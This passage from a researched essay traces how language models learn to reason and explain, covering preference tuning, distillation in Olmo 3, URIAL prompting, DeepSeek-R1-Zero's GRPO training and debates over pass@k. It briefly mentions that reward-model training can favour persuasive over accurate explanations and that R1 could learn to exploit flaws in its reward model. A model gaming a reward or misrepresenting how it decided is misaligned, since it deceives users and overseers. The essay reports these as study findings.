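where σ converts the difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to push InstructGPT towards responses with high scores.

Unlike reinforcement learning on answers, this kind of training can directly shape explanations that come after the answer. The reward model scores the whole response, so the gradient contains the term

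E[ R(x, y, r) ∇ log p(r | x, y) ]

and this term is generally not zero if the score depends on the explanation r. If raters tend to prefer "have fun" with a sentence about friends to "have fun" alone, training makes such sentences more likely. It would also favour a convincing explanation over an accurate account of how the model decided, since raters see only the text.

Whether raters do prefer explained answers is less certain. Ouyang and colleagues' instructions for the final evaluation asked for clear language and warned against overly long or rambling answers. They mentioned explaining only for confusing requests, where a helpful response would ask for clarification and say what was unclear. (During training, the contractors had put helpfulness first, while the final evaluation gave priority to truthfulness and harmlessness.)

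There is better evidence that preference data favours length. *Olmo 3* reports that in a fifth of the pairs judged by a GPT model, the preferred response was at least about 538 tokens longer. For other pairs, the developers used no judge and treated a large model's response as better than a small model's. The large model's responses were usually longer too.

Length is only a rough sign of explanation, because a long response may contain repetition or extra suggestions. Some people also dislike long responses. Olmo 3's developers filtered the conversational part of the data, keeping only pairs of responses whose lengths differed by no more than 100 tokens. In informal tests, they almost always preferred the resulting model, which gave shorter and more direct responses, even though it scored lower on some mathematics tests.

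### Responses from models that already explain

Once some models explained their answers, developers could train other models on their responses. In Alpaca, an early example, a language model generated a broad collection of instructions and then the responses. A later version uses responses from GPT-4. Kunz and Kuhlmann expect models tuned on this data to pick up features of GPT-4's explanations, such as its use of illustrative examples.

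GPT-4 had itself been tuned, so habits that began with paid writers or raters could pass to a new model through text that GPT-4 generated.

Olmo 3 shows how extensive this practice has become, because its developers published the data for each training stage. The table covers the two seven-billion-parameter versions.

| Version and stage | Prompts | Main source of the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Think, instruction tuning | 2,268,468 | Reasoning and answers from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 |
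| Think, preference tuning | 200,000 | Reasoning and answers from Qwen3-32B (preferred) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected) |
| Instruct, instruction tuning | 2,152,112 | Mostly model-written answers, with GPT-4.1 replacing older GPT models |
| Instruct, preference tuning | 259,922 | Pairs from large and small models, and pairs ranked by a GPT model |

About a third of the prompts for Think's instruction tuning come from a single mathematical source, which repeats each problem up to 16 times with different solutions. Another fifth come from a set of programming problems. Ordinary conversation makes up only about 4%, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning for it. Think learned from worked reasoning on almost every kind of request, but far more of that reasoning was about problems with checkable answers than about judgements like the hamburger question.

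About 4% of Olmo 3 Instruct's tuning data (89,981 prompts) still comes from Flan, an older collection of human-made datasets. In a trial with the earlier OLMo 2, adding Flan data to a basic mix raised accuracy on BBH from 29.5% to 35.0% and on GSM8K from 30.1% to 34.7%. Most Flan responses are short answers, so far fewer than 89,981 of the prompts probably come with a human rationale. Models wrote most of the reasoning and explanation that Olmo 3 imitated in tuning.

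Training on reasoning can also help a model that doesn't write out its reasoning. The developers compared an Instruct model that started from Think's weights with one that did not. Starting from Think raised the average score on ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8, while the length of the responses hardly changed. The lack of a written rationale in a response is therefore only weak evidence that rationales didn't shape the model.

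Further training Think to imitate reasoning from Qwen3-32B made it worse. The same responses helped when the developers paired each one with a poor response from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B and trained Think to prefer the Qwen3-32B response.

### How few tokens change

All of this shows that assistants have had plenty of rationales to learn from. It doesn't show that they needed them. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, argue that tuning mainly changes a model's style, and that most of what an assistant knows comes from its base model. They tested this by comparing the two models token by token:

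1. The tuned model writes a full response, always picking its likeliest token.
2. At each position, the base model receives the question and everything the tuned model has written so far.
3. The researchers look up where the tuned model's next token ranks among the base model's predictions.

On 1,000 prompts, the token chosen by the chat version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Two other pairs of models gave similar results. In an answer about a small breed of dog, for example, the base model's choices matched the chat model's on "Chihuahua" and on most of the words about the dog's weight and length.

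The tokens that did change mostly organised the response (for example "However", "Here" and the "1" at the start of a list) or introduced a refusal. The differences were largest near the beginning. After the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could fluently produce the answer itself.

These figures can make the two models seem more alike than they are. The base model was always continuing text that the chat model had written, so the figures don't show whether it would start explaining on its own. If the chance of agreement were 77.7% at every position, independently of the others, the base model would first choose a different token at about the fourth or fifth position on average, and its text could be entirely different from then on.

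A single token can also determine whether the model gives an explanation at all. After "have fun", a base model might rank a full stop as the most likely next token and "because" as the fourth. If tuning moved "because" to first place, a long explanation could follow in which both models would predict nearly all the same words. The method would count only one changed position, even though the tuned model would explain its answer and the base model would not.

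Lin and colleagues' results support the view that much of an explanation's content comes from the base model, though the tendency to start one may still come from tuning. These results fit Wang and Zhou's finding that changing the first token could lead a base model to write out its reasoning.

### Three examples in place of tuning

Lin and colleagues tried to make base models behave like assistants without changing their weights. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a helpful assistant and three sample exchanges before each new request. The added text is only 1,011 tokens long.

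The question in one of the samples is about types of renewable energy. A plain response would just list the sources, such as solar and wind. The URIAL version restates the question, describes each source in a numbered list and ends with a short summary.

GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary requests on several qualities, each from 1 to 5. The table shows the scores for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and the average response length in words over all 1,000 test prompts.

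| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Depth | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, request only | 3.05 | 2.69 | 162 |
| Base, plain examples | 3.32 | 2.67 | 87 |
| Base, URIAL with three examples | 4.22 | 3.88 | 200 |
| Chat version | 4.10 | 3.91 | 247 |

Plain examples made the base model's responses shorter and no deeper, but the URIAL prompt raised its depth score almost to that of the chat version. Three examples can't have taught the model the facts it needed for 800 different requests, so it must already have had most of them. With URIAL, the base Mistral-7B scored higher for depth than the developer's instruction-tuned version, 4.18 to 3.89.

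This is evidence of what a base model can do after a few demonstrations, not of what it does without them. The demonstrations are detailed and explanatory, and Lin and colleagues modelled their layout on the responses of ChatGPT and similar assistants. The base models were therefore copying the style of tuned models from the prompt.

Depth also differs from explanation, since a paragraph on how solar panels work would add depth to a list of energy sources without justifying any judgement. GPT-4 scored the responses. Automatic judges often favour longer responses, but GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's in 87.8% of the comparisons that Lin and colleagues checked. Lin and colleagues also say that tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, programming and agents that carry out tasks.

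Instruction tuning sometimes reduced a model's factual recall. When Lin and colleagues asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the Mistral base model with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while the instruction-tuned version answered that the name had not changed. *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall* (2026) reports a similar loss in a newer model, Gemma-3-27B. The base version scored 0.88 on a recall test, and the tuned version scored 0.59. The size of the loss seemed to depend on the particular tuning run. Tuning can thus make a model more likely to explain its answers but less able to recall some of the facts that a good explanation would need.

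### Self-reference before and after tuning

In a 2026 paper on the research repository Zenodo, Maczan studied a related behaviour, in which models discuss their own processes or express uncertainty about their nature. He used 6,400 generated texts to compare eight base models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma families with their instruction-tuned versions.

The tuned models produced 2.4 times as much self-referential text as the base models. The two averages differed by 0.80 standard deviations (Cohen's d), usually considered a large effect. But the base models also produced such text, at more than 90 times the rate in the control condition. Maczan concludes that self-reference emerges in pre-training and that instruction tuning amplifies and reshapes it.

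He also found that tuning made the models' predictions of the first token of a response far more certain (d = 3.38), which agrees with Lin and colleagues' observation that the largest differences come early. A simple classifier could also distinguish base from tuned models by their internal activations, with 89% to 99% accuracy. The differences therefore go beyond the choice of a few words, though the classifier may have detected many changes unrelated to self-reference.

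A model can write at length about being a language model without giving a reason for any answer, and it can explain that people meet friends to enjoy themselves without mentioning itself. Maczan's results on self-reference therefore don't show how often a base model explains an answer, though they make it more plausible that tuning amplifies existing behaviours in general.

It is also unclear whether base models learned self-reference from people. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on text from other language models. Web pages now contain many chatbot responses, including chatbots' remarks about themselves. A base model could have learned self-reference from those pages, and the behaviour would then have come from another model's instruction tuning. Base models could have learned to explain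 in the same way. This concern applies more directly to Olmo 3, because its developers had already included instructions and reasoning traces in mid-training.

For this reason, even a perfect comparison of a recent base model with its tuned version would measure only what the last round of tuning added. A cleaner test would start from a base model trained on text that predates chatbots and tune two copies on the same requests, with the explanations removed from the responses used to train one of them. If that copy still explained its answers to new questions, the rationales in the tuning data would be unnecessary. If it didn't, the result would be harder to interpret, because training on bare answers might have suppressed an ability the base model had, as it seems to have done with PaLM's reasoning.

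## Reinforcement learning on answers alone, and what the base model already did

A developer can avoid the sample explanations in instruction tuning by skipping that stage. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, using only rewards for correct answers and a set format. They showed it no worked solutions at this stage. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned to write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before each answer and to correct itself as it reasoned.

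R1-Zero's training problems came from mathematics, programming and logic, so it provides evidence about how models reason before answering, but very little about how they explain judgements.

### A base model rewarded for correct answers

Every prompt began with a short description of a conversation in which an assistant first reasons and then answers, with each part inside its own tags. The question followed, and the model continued from "Assistant:".

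Two rules, with equal weight, determined the reward:

- The accuracy reward depended on whether the final answer matched the known one or, for programming problems, whether the code passed a set of tests.
- The format reward depended on whether the reasoning was inside the right tags.

Neither rule depended on the content of the reasoning. The researchers chose not to score that content with another neural network, because a model can learn during training to exploit the scoring network's mistakes.

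The researchers prompted R1-Zero to reason and encouraged this with a format reward, so it didn't begin reasoning on its own. But they didn't specify how long the reasoning should be or whether the model should check its work.

Training took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 responses per question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

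Guo and colleagues also counted how often the model used ten words that they associated with reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back over its steps. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning had led the model to develop self-reflection and checking by itself.

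The word counts are weak evidence for this. The list includes "but" and "however", which any text contains more of as it gets longer. The increase in "wait" also came around the time the researchers doubled the maximum response length, at step 8,200. The rise in accuracy is far more impressive, but it doesn't show whether self-correction was new, which depends on what the base model did before training.

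### What one update does

The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and the method compares each response's reward R with the average for the group. The result is the response's *advantage*:

A = (R − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight responses to a question and two are correct. Apart from the format reward, each correct response gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0.

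1. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25.
2. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433.
3. Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
4. Each wrong response has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The update then changes the weights roughly in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log p(sᵢ | x)

where sᵢ is the i-th response to the question x. This makes the two correct responses more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. (The full method also limits how far the model can move in one update and penalises it for drifting too far from an earlier version.) All the tokens in a response share its advantage. If a correct response contains a "Wait" that contributed nothing, the update still makes that "Wait" more likely.

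If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the rewards for that question, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. STaR avoids this problem by giving the model the correct answer as a hint, but R1-Zero's training included no hints.

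GRPO can therefore only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes. A solution that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts appears in about 1.6% of groups of 16. If it is the only correct response in its group, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect.

However, the responses a model sometimes writes can change during training. Each update affects the probabilities of all responses, so a solution that is practically impossible at the start may become merely rare after 1,000 steps and common after 5,000. The formula shows that the model needs some successes to learn from, but not how much it can improve from there.

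GRPO can also make responses longer for reasons unrelated to better reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO's usual form divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. In the example above, a wrong response of 100 tokens gets −0.0058 per token, and one of 1,000 tokens gets −0.00058, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. When Liu and colleagues removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, a small Qwen2.5 model performed about as well, but its wrong answers were much shorter. Part of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's responses may have had the same cause.

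### Self-correction before the training

Earlier studies had found words such as "wait" in the responses of other base models, but had not tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1-Zero was trained. Liu and colleagues gave it and five other base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They identified self-reflection by combining a keyword search with classification by a language model.

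With R1-Zero's prompt, DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected on its own work fairly often. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, it wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another response, it wrote "Aha!" when it spotted a trigonometric identity. R1-Zero reflected more often on the same questions, but reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

Reinforcement learning therefore made self-correction more frequent in R1-Zero but did not create it. The behaviour may have come from the pre-training data, which Guo and colleagues say contained a great deal of mathematics and code and so exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They did not deliberately include synthetic text, but some of the web pages they collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

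R1-Zero was thus trained without annotated rationales for its tasks, but its base model had certainly seen human rationales and probably synthetic ones too. To exclude the influence of newer reasoning models, Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned version. It can't have learned to reason by imitating o1, but it could still have learned from step-by-step solutions by people and earlier chatbots, which had been appearing online for years.

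The Qwen2.5 models are an even less certain test of what pre-training on ordinary text can do. Liu and colleagues gave six models the bare questions and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each model answered or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every bare question. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with R1-Zero's prompt. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often of the six without it, as one would expect of a model trained mainly to continue text.

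They were also more accurate that way. The table shows two Qwen2.5 base models' average accuracy in per cent on five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Four solved examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| R1-Zero's template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question only | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pre-trained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. This is plausible because the developers had reported using text from chat models in pre-training. If so, these base models had already received something like instruction tuning, and ordinary web text can't explain their ability to reason from a bare question.

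An unsuitable prompt template can make reinforcement learning look more powerful than it is. With R1-Zero's template, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 7.9% before training and about 40% after training on a large and varied set of questions. Without the template, it scored 33.1% before any training, so most of the apparent gain was recovery from the unsuitable template.

Liu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning barely improved Llama-3.2-3B, a base model that was weak at mathematics, but improved it much more after further pre-training on mathematical text. Guo and colleagues saw a similar difference between two seven-billion-parameter models. An earlier model did not improve meaningfully on AIME problems and tended to repeat itself as its responses grew longer, whereas Qwen2-Math-7B did improve. The text a model sees before reinforcement learning therefore seems to limit how much the training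 can improve it.

### Correcting planted errors during pre-training

To find out when self-correction appears, researchers need checkpoints from many points in a model's pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI published these for OLMo 2. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) tested 40 of them, from models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, on six datasets covering mathematics, code, logic and general knowledge.

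In the first kind of test, the model had to overcome somebody else's mistake:

1. The researchers took a correct chain of thought and introduced a small error that led to a wrong answer, usually with the help of another language model.
2. They put the question and the faulty reasoning in the prompt and added the word "Wait,".
3. The checkpoint continued from there, and they checked whether it reached the right answer.

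The second kind of test replaced the planted error with the model's own wrong reasoning. For each model size, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint had answered wrongly, so all checkpoints faced the same questions.

Across 240 pairs of checkpoint and dataset (40 checkpoints, six datasets), the checkpoint corrected at least one planted error in 231 pairs and at least one of its own errors in 154. After 198 billion training tokens, an early checkpoint of the smallest model continued a counting problem with "Wait, we forgot the cow!" and answered 8.

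A single correction is an easy threshold to meet, since some datasets had thousands of items. The researchers also counted every correct answer as a correction, even if the output didn't mention the mistake. A model might have solved the problem afresh without using the faulty reasoning.

Accuracy on planted errors rose with the logarithm of the computing power used in pre-training, with an average correlation of 0.76 across the six datasets (1 would be a perfect straight line). Models also pointed out these errors more often as pre-training went on. The correlation with accuracy was much weaker for the models' own errors, ranging from 0.09 to 0.69. The models increasingly indicated that something was wrong, but often failed to fix it.

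The effect of "Wait," shows how much of this behaviour had to be drawn out. On one set of mathematical problems, the researchers also tried adding nothing and adding "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy with "Wait," closely followed

e × B + (1 − e) × A

where e is how often the model pointed out an error after "Wait,", B is its accuracy when told outright that there was a mistake, and A is its accuracy without any added words when it didn't mention an error. Suppose B is 50%, A is 10%, and the model points out an error in 40% of its responses. The formula then gives 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%.

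Prefilling "Wait," therefore helped mainly by making the models more likely to say that the reasoning was wrong. Once they had said so, they performed about as well as if the researchers had told them it was wrong. This is elicitation by prefilling, and it shows that pre-training gave the models some ability to correct reasoning, but not that they often used that ability unprompted.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, measured how often another base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reflected on its own reasoning unprompted. It did so in about 0.6% of its responses to the 500 problems in MATH500, or roughly three responses. The researchers then gave it the beginnings of solutions written by a version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses, each cut off just before that version had written "wait". The base model then reflected in 18.6% of cases.

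The inserted text was written in the hesitant style of a reasoning model, so some of the increase may be imitation of that style. The base model still had to produce the reflection itself, and the rate stayed far below that of the trained model, which reflected in almost every response. (The two may not be an exact before-and-after pair. Zhu and colleagues name Qwen2.5-1.5B as the trained model's starting point, while Guo and colleagues list the mathematical version, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.)

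Zhu and colleagues also found that the base model's internal activations differed depending on whether it was about to reflect. They used such differences to calculate a direction in the network's activations that they could strengthen or weaken to make the models reflect more or less. Strengthening it raised accuracy by up to 12% on some tests. The base model therefore already had some of the internal mechanisms for reflection, even though it rarely reflected in its text.

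A reflection rate of 0.6% could be enough for reinforcement learning to build on. In a training step of 512 responses, like those used for R1-Zero, about three would contain reflection. If those responses were correct more often than the others, GRPO would make reflection more common in the next step.

### The same training on ten base models

The effect of reinforcement learning on a model's reasoning depends on the base model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied nearly the same method to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. They used about 8,000 mathematical problems and rewarded only correct answers, not format. They then used GPT-4o to identify four behaviours in the models' reasoning: setting subgoals, checking results, backtracking, and working through cases. The table shows average accuracy (%) on a set of mathematics tests.

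| Base model | Before | After | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 5.3 | 18.6 | No noticeable growth |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 22.0 | Checking and working through cases up three- to fourfold |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6 | 49.6 | Checking and backtracking up from almost 0% to about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3 | 55.2 | Little change from a high starting level |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9 | 61.9 | Little change from a high starting level |

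Mistral-Small-24B is the best evidence that reinforcement learning produces reflection. Zeng and colleagues describe its reflection as emerging "from scratch". That may be an overstatement, because a rate like the 0.6% that Zhu and colleagues measured would also look like almost zero. Even so, an increase from rare to half of all responses matters to anyone using the model.

The accuracy of the two larger Qwen models in the table rose a lot without any new kind of reasoning. Mistral-7B's accuracy more than tripled, yet many of its longer responses were incoherent text in mixed languages. Longer responses and higher accuracy are therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to explain its steps.

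Zeng and colleagues also tried training models on ordinary sample solutions before reinforcement learning. This improved the models quickly at first, but after reinforcement learning they performed worse than models trained without this step, and did less checking and backtracking. So annotated rationales were unnecessary for these behaviours and could even hinder them.

### New ability, or the same ability more often

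Researchers still disagree about whether reinforcement learning on answers lets a model solve problems that its base model couldn't, or only makes it solve the same problems more reliably. Most of them measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p in one attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Single-attempt accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. Suppose a test has only two problems, one easy and one hard, with these made-up chances of success in a single attempt:

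| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is more useful to someone who asks once, but the base model is more likely to solve both problems if it can try 256 times.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that, across several families of models, those trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one or a few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in one mathematics test than its trained counterpart.

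The base models received the same prompts as the trained models, with no solved examples. Many of the base models' responses were badly formatted or made no sense, but with enough attempts, some were correct.

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that each model had solved. The base model had given at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had done so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six. Lucky guesses evidently don't explain most of the base model's successes.

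Yue and colleagues also found that the trained models' solutions were already reasonably likely under the base models. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made existing kinds of reasoning more frequent without adding new ones. The finding that two opening tokens can recover much of the gain fits this view. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's reasoning did expand the range of problems it could solve.

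Zeng and colleagues got the opposite result with Mistral-Small-24B. The trained model scored 13 to 30 percentage points higher than its base model at every number of attempts up to 128. Yue and colleagues had also tested models that Zeng and colleagues trained, but those were from the Qwen2.5 family and Llama-3.1-8B. The choice of base model may explain part of the conflict, since Mistral-Small-24B hardly ever checked its work before training and so had more to gain. The base model might also have caught up if given more attempts.

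Later replies question whether a falling pass@k shows that the model has learned nothing new. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that most of standard training goes to problems the model can already solve. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for this training.) If one of eight attempts succeeds, the estimated chance of success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it makes the model's responses less varied, so the model does worse on other problems.

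Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained for 20 passes through the data. Between the fifth pass and the last, average accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable.

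Some of those crossings could be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, so "unsolvable" problems can become "solvable" without any change in the model. A second result is harder to attribute to chance: when Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

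Under GRPO, groups containing only wrong answers would have had no effect. Chen and colleagues gave wrong answers a reward of −1, and the model presumably learned by making its failed attempts less likely, which left more probability for other approaches. These still had to be approaches the base model could already produce.

Cai and colleagues added a few outside solutions instead. They identified problems that a model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, and trained it on a stronger model's reasoning for about 20 of them. They then returned to reinforcement learning, and repeated the process three times. Averaged over five starting models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The method also selected problems by difficulty, so the borrowed reasoning may not explain the whole gain. At least three of the five models had already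 been through instruction tuning or similar training. Still, the result suggests that a small number of rationales can help a model where rewards for answers don't.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that a model can gain a new ability by becoming more reliable at old ones. In their example, a problem has five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises accuracy on each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

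Wang, Li and colleagues tested this on invented algebraic systems, so that the models couldn't have seen the problems in pre-training. The models trained only on single operations and then faced problems with two to five operations. Their success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning gives models the ability to solve problems they couldn't solve before, though it also made them worse at some individual tasks.

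Whether this counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts the model is allowed. Wang, Li and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails in all of 128 attempts. With a 0.24% chance of success per attempt, the model in their example would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and a 92% chance in 1,024. Someone who allowed more attempts would say that the model could solve the problem all along.

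The difference between 0.24% and 17% is enormous in practice. But the model could already carry out each step some of the time, and that matters more for the question of where reasoning comes from. Even the studies that credit reinforcement learning with new abilities start from a base model that can do part of the task.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. It suggests that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing solutions when the base model already succeeds, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of the model's competence. That would explain much of the disagreement, since the studies used different models and problems of different difficulty. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning changed what models were likely to write, but not how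 they internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. This supports the view that training mainly changes how often models produce solutions they already had, at least for arithmetic.

### Why DeepSeek went back to examples

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. The model was also much worse at ordinary requests than at mathematics. Guo and colleagues therefore put examples back into the training for DeepSeek-R1, the model that DeepSeek offered to the public as its main product.

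The researchers first trained the base model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, and then used reinforcement learning. Next, they trained on about 800,000 sample responses. For about 600,000 of these, mostly on mathematics and programming, an intermediate model wrote the reasoning, and the researchers kept only the correct responses. The rest covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions. For some of these, another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote a chain of thought, and people checked the results.

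On the 2024 AIME, R1 scored 79.8%, only slightly better than R1-Zero's 77.9%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic comparison of responses to everyday requests, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%. Rewards for correct answers were enough for competition mathematics, but not for the clear and helpful responses people expect from a chatbot.

In the final stage of training, a reward model scored how helpful R1's responses to general requests were, using only the text after the reasoning. Training could therefore directly shape the explanations that users read, as preference tuning does in other chatbots. Guo and colleagues used these scores only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because they found that longer training on them could lead R1 to exploit flaws in the reward model.

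They used supervised examples for tasks like these because they had no reliable way to check the answers automatically. Explanations of judgements have the same problem. A simple rule can check that "have fun" is the right answer to the hamburger question, but not whether a sentence about friends is a good reason for it.

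## Tracing explanation behaviour to the training data

Rewards for correct answers can only strengthen what a base model already sometimes writes, so the reasoning they build on must come from the model's earlier training text. To find out which text matters, researchers have trained models on data from small artificial worlds, estimated how much individual documents affect a finished model, and retrained models on edited text. Almost all of this work concerns reasoning written before an answer, mostly in mathematics.

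### Why writing steps helps at all

A model receives no new information while it writes a chain of thought. The steps come from the same weights that could have produced the answer directly, so it isn't obvious why they should help.

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that reasoning step by step helps because training text is *local*, meaning that a document usually covers only a few closely related things. Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the city's climate, but the page on France is unlikely to describe the climate of Paris. A model asked about the climate of France's capital should therefore do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

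The argument works for any chain of three variables. Suppose A, B and C are each 0 or 1, and each value is equally common. B matches A 90% of the time, C matches B 80% of the time, and A affects C only through B. The training text mentions A together with B, and B together with C, but never A together with C. If A is 1, the probability that C is 1 is

P(C=1 | A=1) = P(B=1 | A=1) P(C=1 | B=1) + P(B=0 | A=1) P(C=1 | B=0)

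= 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The training data doesn't show how C varies with A, so a model that predicts C directly can use only how common each value of C is, which gives an estimate of 0.5. If the model writes a value for B first, it can use the relationships between A and B and between B and C, which both appear many times in the data. Its estimate then averages 0.74 over many responses.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that this advantage holds for chains of any length when the model trains only on neighbouring pairs. Their proof assumes that training also pulls every prediction slightly towards an even split. In the example, this might turn the 90% into 86% and the 80% into 77%. The estimate through B would then be 0.86 × 0.77 + 0.14 × 0.23 = 0.69, which is less accurate than before but still much closer to 0.74 than the direct estimate of 0.5.

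They then tested the idea on ten artificial networks, each with 100 variables and random links between them. For each network, they trained a small language model from scratch on a million samples, with lines such as "X42=1". In the main condition, each sample contained only variables from one neighbourhood of the network, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. They gave the model one variable from such a pair and asked for the other, either directly or after the model had chosen other variables and written values for them.

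The model's estimates were clearly more accurate when it wrote out other variables first. This advantage almost vanished when each training sample contained nearly all the variables. Writing other variables first also failed to produce reliable estimates when the training samples used neighbourhoods from a different network, so that the variables in a sample had little to do with one another. Making the model write irrelevant variables didn't help. For related pairs that had appeared together in training, the model's direct predictions were already almost perfect.

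The training text contained no explanations, and the researchers used no demonstrations or rewards. The experiment therefore shows that a model can write useful intermediate steps without having seen a rationale. However, the format of the samples helped somewhat, because each one named a target variable at the top and gave its value last, so the model had learned to write other things before the target. Ordinary text doesn't always put anything between a question and its answer, and a base model often answers at once. Locality explains why writing intermediate steps helps a model, but it doesn't explain why the model starts writing them.

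Locality might also explain why a chain of thought helped so little on CommonsenseQA in Wei and colleagues' experiments. Text about eating with friends often mentions having fun, so a model may not need an intermediate step to connect the two. Nobody seems to have checked this against real training data.

### Which documents affect a worked answer

In a real model, the most direct way to measure a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and compare the two versions. This is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used *influence functions*, which estimate the result without retraining. If training gave a document x a small extra weight ε, the model's error f on a particular response would change by about

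−ε ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and L for its error in predicting the document. The two gradients describe how changes to the weights would affect the model's predictions of the response and the document. A document has a positive influence if the changes that make it more predictable also make the response more predictable. The matrix H describes how the overall training error curves as the weights change, and its inverse converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move. H is too large to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so the researchers approximated it.

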